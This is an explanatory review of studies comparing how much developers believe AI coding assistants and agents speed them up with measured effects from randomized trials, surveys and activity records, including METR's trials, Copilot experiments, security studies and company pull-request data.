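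The repeat trial fits none of the three measures well. Participants chose tasks knowing what agents could do, and some said this had changed the kind of work they attempted. They then withheld from the trial some of the tasks best suited to AI, so the remaining tasks differed from their old work and covered only part of their new work.

### Beliefs in the repeat, and later work

METR's update does not compare what the developers in the repeat believed with how long they took. It mentions that some reported very high speedups but adds that such reports can be quite unreliable. Part of the comparison could be made from the public data that TFD used, which include a forecast with and without AI for each task. But METR has not reported an average forecast to compare with the measured −18% and −4%, or an average estimate made afterwards.

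The 39-point perception gap therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. It may have shrunk since then because the tools improved. A developer who still believed in late 2025 that AI saved 20% of their time would have been almost right if the true saving was near 18%. The gap may also have persisted if developers' expectations rose as the tools improved, and the refusals to work without AI suggest that expectations did rise.

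In February 2026 METR listed several ways to continue its research. Shorter, more intensive and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. If METR set the tasks, developers could no longer withhold any, but the work would be less like what they normally do. METR could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would reduce developers' temptation to withhold tasks but probably drive away more of the keenest AI users. As of early October 2026, METR does not appear to have published another randomized trial of developers' speed, though it published a survey of perceived effects in May.

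## Other experiments with programmers

In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Earlier experiments with programmers found different errors. In one, people using AI finished a job in less than half the time but thought they had saved only about a third. In others, people liked an assistant that had no measurable effect on their work, or wrote less secure code with AI and thought it more secure. These experiments appeared between 2021 and 2024 and tested code completion and chat assistants that newer tools have since surpassed, but no coding agents. The effects they measured are out of date, but the experiments show that people can overestimate or underestimate AI's help.

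### An underestimated gain

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript. They randomly gave 45 GitHub Copilot, which suggested lines and whole functions as people typed. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI language model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. The other 50 worked without Copilot, but everyone could search the internet.

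The server had to pass twelve automatic tests. The clock started when a participant received a copy of the project and stopped at their first submission that passed all the tests. Participants earned more for finishing faster, from $20 for over 150 minutes to $160 for 30 minutes or less. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 56% less than the average of 161 minutes for those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

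In an exit survey, the Copilot group estimated how much faster they had finished than they would have without the tool. The control group watched a one-minute demonstration video and estimated how much faster they would have finished with Copilot. Both groups' estimates averaged 35%.

It isn't clear whether participants meant the 35% as a saving in time or an increase in speed. Peng and colleagues describe the question in one place as how much *faster* people finished and in another as a gain or loss in *productivity*. The table shows both calculations for someone who took 71 minutes with Copilot.

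| | Time without Copilot | Time saved | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate read as 35% less time | 109 minutes | 35% | −21 points |
| Estimate read as 35% more speed | 96 minutes | 26% | −30 points |
| Measured | 161 minutes | 56% | |

Participants underestimated the help, whether their 35% estimate referred to time saved or to increased speed. Peng and colleagues compare it with a measured "55.8% increase" in productivity, but 55.8% is the reduction in time, which is equivalent to working 126% faster. If participants meant speed, their estimate was 91 percentage points too low.

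The underestimate is less certain than METR's overestimate. Both readings of the 35% lie inside the confidence interval for the measured saving, so the true saving could have been close to what participants guessed. Four people in the control group also took more than 300 minutes, and leaving them out would lower that group's average to at most 143 minutes and the saving to at most about 50%. That is still well above the estimate, so participants probably did underestimate Copilot, though perhaps by less than the gap between the headline figures.

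The job advertisement may have contributed to the error by giving a maximum of around one hour for a task that took people without Copilot 161 minutes. Someone who finished in 71 minutes with Copilot had little reason to think they would have needed so much longer without it. If they underestimated the time needed without Copilot, they would also have underestimated how much it helped.

The two groups gave the same average estimate, although one had used Copilot and had to imagine working without it, while the other had to imagine working with it. This may be a coincidence, or both groups may have relied more on their general opinion of such tools than on the session they had just finished.

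Using Copilot made people value it more, even though their average estimate of the gain was no higher than the control group's. In the survey, the highest monthly price at which people said they would want to hear about the product's release averaged $27.25 in the Copilot group and $16.91 in the control group.

Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task was small, new and self-contained and required no knowledge of an existing program, which suited Copilot. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

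### Preference without a measured gain

People can also favour a tool that doesn't measurably improve their work. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig, 2021) reports a test of a plugin that predates Copilot. A programmer described in English what a piece of code should do, and the plugin listed short passages of code, some generated by a language model and others taken from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

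The 31 participants worked on Python tasks ranging from file handling to machine learning, some with the plugin and some without. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in speed or correctness. After they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the estimated effect on time was less than a tenth of its standard error. Solutions written with the plugin scored slightly higher for correctness, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

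Fifteen participants rated the experience as at least somewhat positive, 15 were neutral and one was somewhat negative. Those who liked the plugin said it saved them from switching to the browser or reminded them of commands they half remembered. One participant thought it saved time on easy tasks, such as going through the files in a folder, but didn't help with data processing or machine learning. Because about half the group was neutral, this is weak evidence of an illusion.

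The preference was much clearer in *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022), which used three of those tasks to test Copilot. Each of its 24 participants, nearly all students, did one task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, an older tool that suggests only the next word or symbol. They had 20 minutes per task.

| | Copilot | IntelliSense |
|---|---|---|
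| Average time | 9 min 18 s | 10 min 23 s |
| Failed attempts, out of 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Average helpfulness rating, out of 7 | 6.16 | 4.45 |

Nineteen participants preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful. They liked having a starting point instead of an empty file, even when the suggested code was wrong, and they had to search the internet less. But Copilot made no significant difference to the time they took (p = 0.53) or to the number of failures. In three of the five failures with Copilot, it produced incorrect code and the participant spent the remaining time trying to repair it.

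This does not prove that the participants were mistaken. On the tasks they completed, people took about 10% less time with Copilot, but an experiment with 24 people is too small to tell whether a difference of that size is real. Seven participants said that Copilot can save time, but Vaithilingam and colleagues did not report estimates of how much time it saved them. Participants could also prefer Copilot because it spares them a search, without believing that it makes them faster.

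The participants also distinguished between liking Copilot and trusting it, so asking only which tool they preferred would have missed their doubts about its code. Only ten felt more confident in Copilot's code than in IntelliSense's suggestions, and twelve said Copilot's code was hard to understand and change.

### Ratings of different assistants

If programmers can sense how much an assistant helps, they should rate the more useful ones higher. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 participants, about 80% of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to solve short programming problems. One group worked without AI, and each of the other participants used one of seven assistants, three that completed code and four that answered questions in a chat window.

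The assistants ran on the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama (a family of open models from Meta), GPT-3.5 and, for chat only, GPT-4o. They had no access to the problem descriptions, so participants had to convey what they wanted, much as they would at work.

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per problem. The table shows how much this time changed with each model. The times combine completion and chat, but the last column covers completion only.

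| Model | Change in completion time | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7b | +2.5% | 4.2 | 9% |
| CodeLlama 34b | −16% | 3.3 | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | −19.5% | 5.1 | 15% |

Programmers who used the larger CodeLlama model worked faster than those who used the smaller one, but gave their model a lower rating. Among people who used the chat versions, those with the larger model were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correspond to their performance.

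That conclusion depends heavily on one model. GPT-3.5 had both the highest rating of the three models in the table and the largest saving, as one would expect if ratings followed usefulness. The difference between the two CodeLlama models in accepted suggestions was not significant either (p = 0.19). Each participant used only one assistant, so nobody compared the two and chose the worse one. The larger model's rating of 3.3 reflects how it compared with participants' own expectations.

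Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the model. Of the comments on how to improve its code completions, 54% mentioned a lack of context, such as suggestions that were unrelated to the preceding code or in the wrong programming language, compared with 32% and 28% for the other two models. In the chat window, the model took about ten seconds to answer, while the others took about five. The delay did not significantly slow anyone's work, but some participants found it annoying.

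Comparing chat with code completion gives firmer evidence of a mismatch between perceived and actual performance. Participants rated chat as significantly more helpful (p < 0.001), although people performed about equally well with either form of the same model.

Whether participants kept the suggestions they accepted was more informative. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model stayed unchanged more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model, which matches the order of the measured times. The acceptance rate alone can mislead because people often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it.

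The benefit also depends on how it is measured. The time saving with GPT-3.5 was significant (p = 0.04), but no assistant significantly increased the number of problems people solved in 35 minutes. A participant who judged the assistant by how many problems they finished could reasonably have thought it made no difference.

### Less secure code that seemed safer

Programmers can also misjudge the security of their code, since code that works can still be open to attack. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 participants, mostly students, had up to two hours to solve security-related tasks. Thirty-three could use the internet and a version of Codex (codex-davinci-002), and the other 14 could use only the internet. Two raters judged the security of each solution without relying on its author's opinion.

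The table gives the share of solutions that the raters classed as fully secure.

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The group with AI did worse on four of the five tasks. Participants rated the security of their own solution after each task, and the group with AI gave higher ratings on average for all five. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with AI rated its security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without.

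The evidence that AI made the code less secure is weaker than the pattern in the table suggests. The control group had 14 people, so each person changes its percentage by seven points. In a regression over all the tasks, which allowed for training and experience, the odds of a secure solution with AI were about half the odds without it, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Perry and colleagues found significant differences on particular tasks, but at least one is doubtful. They write that 36% of the AI group and 7% of the control group wrote database code open to injection, in which an attacker slips commands into the input. In their results table, the control group's figure is 21%, which would make the difference not significant.

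Even if AI had no effect on security, the higher ratings would be a problem, because nothing in the results suggests they were justified. Participants gave their ratings on an agreement scale, so their overconfidence cannot be expressed in percentage points.

One participant's work shows how the error can arise. The assistant supplied code for signing messages that used an unsafe software library. The participant added a missing line, wrote tests and submitted the code after it passed. The tests checked that the code signed messages, but they could not detect that the signatures were insecure. Programmers quickly find out whether code runs but often get no feedback on whether it is safe, so they can be overconfident in code that works right away.

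Participants who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On the folder task, those who wrote secure code rated their trust in the AI to produce secure code at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 among those who wrote insecure code. People who know more about security may both trust the AI less and write better code, so this doesn't show that distrust makes code safer. Participants with security experience did copy less of the AI's output on most tasks, including the encryption task, where they copied 9% of it and the others copied 22%.

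*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a milder effect on the code itself. Students had two weeks to program a shopping list in C, a language where memory mistakes often create security holes. Half were assigned code completion from an older version of Codex (code-cushman-001). Of the 105 who signed up, 58 produced code that the researchers could analyze. The AI group produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group's. Students in the AI group wrote 63% of their bugs themselves, and 36% came from suggestions they accepted.

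The programming language may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The only task on which Perry and colleagues found no disadvantage from AI was also in C. Nobody copied the assistant's output directly on that task, but the students studied by Sandoval and colleagues accepted suggestions in C and still did little worse. These students also had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests, while Perry's participants had two hours for everything. Using AI therefore does not always make code less secure, and programmers cannot tell from the tool alone whether their code has become less safe.

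### Task type, experience and wording

Only Peng and colleagues and METR asked programmers to estimate how much AI had helped them, so only these two studies can show the size and direction of a perception gap. If both estimates refer to time, Peng's participants thought they had saved 35% and METR's thought they had saved 20%. Peng's participants had in fact saved 56%, so they underestimated the effect by 21 points, while METR's took 19% longer and overestimated it by 39. The beliefs differ by 15 points and the measured effects by 75, so most of the difference between the two gaps comes from AI's actual effect on the work.

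Task type is a plausible reason for the difference in measured effects. Peng's participants started a small program from an outline, while METR's worked in large projects with years of history. Mozannar and colleagues also found that the effect varied by task, though they call these results only suggestive. AI reduced the time for problems that involved rearranging data by 26.3% and for edits to existing code by 17.1%, but it increased the time for algorithmic puzzles by 11.4%. A programmer who assumed that AI always saves 25% would be about right for the data problems but would overestimate the saving on the puzzles by about 36 percentage points.

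Differences between tools can't fully explain the differing results. Vaithilingam and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both tested early versions of Copilot, but Vaithilingam's team found a time saving of about 10%, which could be due to chance, while Peng's team found a saving of 56%. The tasks differed, but so did the participants, time limits and pay, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

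Less experienced programmers may gain more from AI, as they appeared to among Peng's freelancers. Using the tool might also correct mistaken beliefs about how much it helps, but there is little evidence that it does. Peng's participants gave the same average estimate whether they had used Copilot or only watched a video about it, and METR's developers barely lowered their estimates during the trial.

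RDEL's newsletter article *How do AI coding tools actually change developer work?* describes a three-week randomized trial of Copilot at Microsoft, in which participants wrote daily diary entries and researchers collected activity records. Before the trial, 86% of those who had used AI coding tools agreed that they were useful, compared with 44% of those who had not. This difference doesn't show that using the tools changed anyone's mind, because people who expected them to be useful were probably the first to try them.

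DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity, reports that only about 20% of the developers surveyed before the trial trusted AI-generated code and 30% thought the tools reliable. Most were cautious whether or not they had used AI before. Developers can evidently think a tool useful while doubting what it produces, much like the students who preferred Copilot without feeling more confident in its code.

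The wording of the questions accounts for much of the apparent disagreement among the other experiments, because their participants judged different things.

| Experiment | What participants judged | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Percentage gain from Copilot | Time to pass twelve tests |
| Xu and colleagues | Overall experience | Time and correctness |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | Preference and helpfulness | Time and failures |
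| Mozannar and colleagues | Helpfulness | Time and problems solved |
| Perry and colleagues | Security and correctness of their own code | The same, as judged by raters |

Perry and colleagues asked participants about the same quality they measured, so the participants could be clearly wrong. In the three experiments above theirs in the table, people judged a tool's helpfulness or their experience of it, while the researchers measured speed and results. Their answers can differ from the measurements without anyone being mistaken. However, wording does not explain why Peng's participants erred in the opposite direction from METR's, because Peng's participants underestimated the gain whether they meant time or speed.

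More recent research has the same problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants published since 2023 and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. A single study typically used five. Findings based on opinions were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral or negative ones. This agrees with METR's finding that people tend to overestimate AI, but the evidence is indirect because the review compares studies that often measured different things. A neutral result may also mean only that a study was too small to detect a benefit.

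Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and deliberately let them define productivity themselves. The engineers consistently said that their productivity had improved, but also that their experience of work had worsened, especially in concentration and mental effort. They evidently did not just mean that work felt easier, but it is unclear whether they meant speed, output or something else.

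Of the three explanations, task type has the most support, though mainly as an explanation of why AI's real effect varies. Experience is hard to separate from task type because METR's developers were both highly experienced and working on code they knew well. To separate them, researchers would need to give programmers with different levels of experience the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, assign AI at random, and ask after each task how many minutes AI had saved or added.

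## Developers' surveys compared with records of their work

Most experiments with programmers have involved a few dozen to a few hundred people, often on tasks that researchers set. Surveys and activity records cover many more people in their normal jobs. In a METR survey from early 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Activity records show that developers who adopt AI write far more code but finish and publish only slightly more software. Many developers therefore seem to overestimate how much AI helps them, although very few of these studies both asked people for their opinion and measured the same people's work.

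### What METR's respondents reported

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had 12 years of programming experience but seven months with coding agents. Half regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked about speed and value separately. Speed is the difference in how long tasks take, and value is whatever the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median answer for speed was 3x, equivalent to taking 67% less time. The median answers for value were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question.

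METR asked respondents three questions about the value of their work. One was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was about a fraction of the value, which METR meant to be the inverse of the answer in months. If AI had doubled the value of someone's work, they should have answered two months, at least two copies and one half.

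METR expected the fractions to be the inverse of the months, but they differed noticeably. It also expected people to name a higher number of copies, because dividing one person's job among several is less efficient, but the answers were not clearly higher. The choice of question could therefore change the typical reported gain from 40% to 100%.

METR had expected the speed answers to be higher than the value answers, because people with AI take on tasks that have become quick but aren't very important. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken her 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of her work, the week's tasks would have taken her 3.9 weeks without it (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). She could correctly report a speed of 3.9x, even if the website hardly matters to her research. METR was surprised that the speed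 and value answers did not differ by more.

Respondents also estimated their gain in value, with medians of 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 estimate can be loosely compared with METR's first trial, which took place around then. Developers in that trial forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, equivalent to working 1.32 times as fast, but METR measured their speed with AI at 0.84 times their speed without it. The survey respondents' estimate for early 2025 is therefore close to the trial developers' forecast and well above their measured speed. The respondents were different people and may have gained more, but nothing in their answers suggests that hindsight had made them more sceptical.

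### How far to trust the answers

METR gave each survey response penalty points for contradictions and other signs of carelessness, such as claiming more experience with agents than with language models in general. It removed ten of 359 responses for having too many points. Only about a third of respondents had no points, and the most common problem was an impossible division of working time. Changing how strict the filter was did not affect most of the main results, but it could change the median for speed.

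Answers to the different questions about value were moderately correlated, which shows that respondents had a fairly stable opinion but not that it was correct. METR acknowledges that it had few ways to test whether the answers matched reality.

It also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence that the gains are real. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents said they would give up more than their whole salary. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor guide to productivity gains, because most of the benefit goes to the employer.

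METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the perception gap in the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or they may have overreacted to it. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to work that it helps with more. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff judged more accurately. If knowing about that one trial changed their answers, people's estimates of their own productivity depend on more than their experience at work.

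METR examined the seven people who had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents' abilities in ways that did not match METR's own impression. One person seemed to have agents completing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of the work more than its value. The last two had given too little information to judge. METR chose these cases because they were extreme and judged them informally, so they provide little evidence about someone who answered 2x.

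The respondents to METR's survey are not a representative sample of technical workers. METR recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. About 70% of participants were paid, on average $200. METR suspects significant selection effects.

### Staff surveys at AI companies

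AI companies survey their staff about productivity partly to learn how much AI is speeding up its own development. Their published surveys have mostly been small. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, describe surveys of fewer than 20 people for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and a Slack poll of 130 people for Claude Mythos. METR's own respondents reported a gain for March 2026 similar to the one in the Opus 4.6 survey.

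METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer by imagining how long their current tasks would take without AI. Like the academic with the website, they would then include tasks they would never have done by hand, and their answers would overstate the gain in value. METR recommends asking about value instead, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who do the work. Managers can compare several employees and may be less attached to the tools, but like the employees themselves, they can't observe how those employees would have performed without AI.

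Even an accurate estimate of each researcher's gain would not show how much faster the company makes progress. Agents may contribute research of their own, and the company may reorganise its work around them. Researchers could also write code three times as fast while their experiments still take as long to run.

### Smaller savings at a bank

Developers sometimes report only small gains. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Eighty-six percent were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, which is less than 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

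Engineers' satisfaction was only weakly correlated with the time they reported saving (r = 0.34). Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while more than 100 others reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. Like the students who preferred Copilot without finishing measurably faster, the very satisfied group evidently valued something other than time. In interviews, some engineers said that they no longer had to search the web or interrupt colleagues for help.

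The highest option on the questionnaire was "2+ hours per week", so someone who saved ten hours would have given the same answer as someone who saved two. This limited how large a gain the survey could measure, but it doesn't explain why most people chose the lower options. Chen and colleagues also considered using automatic records, such as how often engineers accepted Copilot's suggestions, but could not obtain reliable figures for everyone.

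A survey's results may depend as much on how developers were recruited as on the questions. Looi (2026) surveyed 147 developers, recruited through his own email and social media contacts, for *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*. Of these, 60% reported saving more than three hours on coding, though his table of results gives no period for the saving. Developers who used AI more often also reported larger gains, but this may be because people who already believe in AI use it more.

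The bank's engineers and METR's respondents gave very different accounts of AI's benefits. The engineers judged Copilot in a company-wide survey, while METR's respondents volunteered for a study of AI use, and half of them regularly used a coding agent. Without records of both groups' work, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the tools, the people or the wording of the questions.

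### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used activity records to measure each step from writing code to publishing it for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. Developers bundle their commits into a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before adding it to the project. From time to time, developers package the project as a release, a numbered version for users.

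They distinguished three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task. The table shows how much they estimated activity increased for developers who had adopted all three, using figures from the version dated May 27, 2026.

| Measure | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
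| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same pattern appears for individual tools. Code completion increased lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Agents working alongside the developer increased lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A developer could cite any of these figures as evidence of AI's effect on their work.

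Because nobody assigned these tools at random, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They did not use developers from the same year who showed no sign of adopting AI, since many of them were probably using it privately. People also tend to try a new tool on a day when they are already busy coding, which would make any tool appear to increase activity. The researchers therefore chose matches who were similarly active on the adoption date and over the 12 weeks before it, and repeated the analysis with coding tools that don't use AI. Some selection effects could remain, for example if people adopt an agent just as they begin a large project.

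Their explanation for the shrinking gains is that people still have to do some of the work at each step. If the previous step produces *A* times as much as before and the amount of human work stays the same, their model multiplies the output of the next step by

[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a step depends on the previous step's output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of that output can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code multiplies the next step's output by (0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next step's output by only 26%, because people would still have to review the code and fit it together.

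Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new applications increased overall from mid-2025, sharply on two of the sites and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra applications may have been poor, or users may not yet have found them. The study leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, where AI could have had a different effect.

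*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated a much smaller increase in coding activity than Demirer and colleagues did. It used a program that recognises AI-generated code to analyse over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Estimates from commit records can therefore differ as widely as survey results. Demirer and colleagues estimated the change for individual developers after they adopted specific tools, whereas the 3.6% is an average that includes people who used AI little or not at all.

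### Finished tasks inside companies

Companies often record which tasks developers complete and how much code they write. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, analysed such records using data from Jellyfish. Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of their paper and put the sample at 100,000 engineers in 500 companies. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the amount of code rose by about 30% after companies introduced coding agents, commits by a fifth and pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed tasks and larger features did not change significantly.

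The average pull request review took 49% longer, and reviewers left 35% more comments and asked for changes more often. Writing code had become faster, but some of the time its authors saved became extra work for their colleagues. The change in finished tasks was not statistically significant, though there could still have been a modest increase. Centrum.cz gives no confidence interval, so readers can't judge how large an increase is plausible.

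IT Brew reports that GitLab, a software development platform, surveyed 1,528 professionals, and 85% thought AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. GitLab has a commercial interest in this result because it sells tools for the later steps, but the result agrees with the company records. Developers may therefore judge correctly where work is piling up, even if they misjudge how much time AI saves them.

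### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It also uses logs from the two main AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code, which show when each developer started using them and how heavily.

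The company reached its target after ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This comparison credits AI with everything that changed at the company during that time. To separate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it:

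log(*y*) = α + β₁ × *Adopted* + β₂ × log(1 + *L*) + θ × *Post* + ε

*y* is a developer's number of pull requests in a month, and α is a constant for each developer. *Adopted* is 1 in months when they used AI, *L* is the number of lines they had written with AI up to the previous month, *Post* is 1 after the announcement, and ε is the unexplained remainder. At the usage levels of April 2026, adoption contributed 0.14 to the logarithm, accumulated use 0.45 and the announcement −0.05. These add up to 0.54, which means *e*^0.54, or 1.72, times as many pull requests.

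He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.46, which also adjusts for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Other methods give lower estimates.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025, no adjustment | 2.09 times |
| Before and after adoption, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 times |
| The same, adjusted for calendar month | 1.46 times |
| Average since adoption, compared only with people who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

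The two estimates in the last row are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think they are too low, because these methods attribute most of the steep rise in early 2026 to calendar time. But the range of estimates shows how uncertain the effect remains even with complete records. Most of the preferred estimate comes from accumulated use, which is also hard to interpret because productive developers accumulate more AI-written code.

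The difference between 2.09 and 1.46 also suggests how an honest developer could overestimate AI's help. Suppose a developer at this company correctly counted their pull requests, found that they had slightly more than doubled, and credited AI with the whole increase. Their perceived effect would be +109%. If the true effect for them was the preferred estimate of +46%, they would overestimate it by 63 percentage points, because they compared their current output with their past output instead of with what they would have produced now without AI.

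He and colleagues found little sign that the public target had tempted developers to open pull requests just to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made it shrink. New features and bug fixes increased by more than pull requests overall. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, but this explained at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures how useful the extra code was. The load on each reviewer doubled, and a growing share of pull requests received only an automated review.

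Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, but the 12% gain was not statistically significant. This fits METR's explanation of its first trial, which involved large, mature projects. It is also relevant to a prediction in *Vibe Coding*, a review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), that the gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. The company's newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference.

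The company offered unusually favourable conditions for AI use, with paid tools, no usage limits and strong encouragement from management. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average. Even there, their preferred estimate is an increase of about 50% in a measure based on the number of code changes, not their value.

### How a survey and a log can both be right

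A developer who reports a large gain and an analyst who finds a small one may both be correct if they are considering different tasks. An academic who made a website that nobody had asked for would count it in a survey, but a list of completed tasks would not include it. Surveys also cover work that a code repository does not record, such as understanding an unfamiliar program or preparing a presentation. Demirer and colleagues relied mostly on public projects, but many of the developers they studied may have done most of their work in private ones.

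Time saved and output are also different quantities. An engineer at BNY Mellon who saves an hour a week might use it to work on design, help a colleague or leave work earlier, and her number of pull requests would stay the same. Output can also increase when no time is saved, for example when people work on more days, as they did at the company with the target.

A developer's gain from AI can differ from her team's. Suppose a change takes one developer four hours to write and another an hour to review. With AI, writing takes three hours, but reviewing takes an hour and a half because the code is longer and less familiar. The first developer saves 25% of her time, but the team's total time falls by only 10%, from five hours to four and a half. If the reviewer was already fully occupied, the team may finish fewer changes than before, even though the first developer was right about how much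 time she saved.

These differences may account for much of the gap between METR's survey and the activity records. The survey's median estimate for speed, 3x, is close to the 2.8 times as many commits that Demirer and colleagues found, and its estimates for value, 1.4x to 2x, are closer to their figures for projects and releases. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the people, tasks and periods differ. Still, a developer's claim to work three times as fast is more plausible if it refers to the code they write rather than the software they deliver.

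These differences cannot explain every discrepancy. In METR's first trial, developers judged the time they had spent on the same tasks that METR measured, so the 39-point gap in that trial means their beliefs were wrong.

### Belief and measurement for the same people

To measure a perception gap, researchers need figures for both perceived and actual performance, covering the same people and work and using the same unit. METR knows of only one field experiment that provides both, its own trial from early 2025. Peng and colleagues' experiment with Copilot also did so, but only for one small assigned task. The surveys from METR, BNY Mellon and Looi did not measure people's actual output. The studies by He and colleagues and by Demirer and colleagues used activity data but did not ask developers how they thought they had performed.

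METR observes that surveys usually report larger gains than experiments do, but most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. Some of the difference could reflect progress in AI, so general comparisons between surveys and experiments are weak evidence that survey respondents overestimate their gains.

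Studies that follow the same developers over time could show whether their beliefs change along with their output. Vella and Blincoe note that researchers who have combined long-term activity data with surveys questioned developers only once. Researchers can use a single survey to test whether the developers whose output rose most also report the largest gains, but not whether a developer who first estimated a 50% gain lowered that estimate when their output rose by only 10%.

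Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, but they had no logs of the engineers' work. Eighty-two percent said that with AI they spent less time writing code, and over the six months the engineers' attention shifted somewhat further towards checking. They may not have saved time overall, because directing, evaluating and correcting the AI also takes time. Vella and Blincoe asked separately about writing, reviewing, testing and other tasks, so records of the same activities could have shown which of the reported changes were real.

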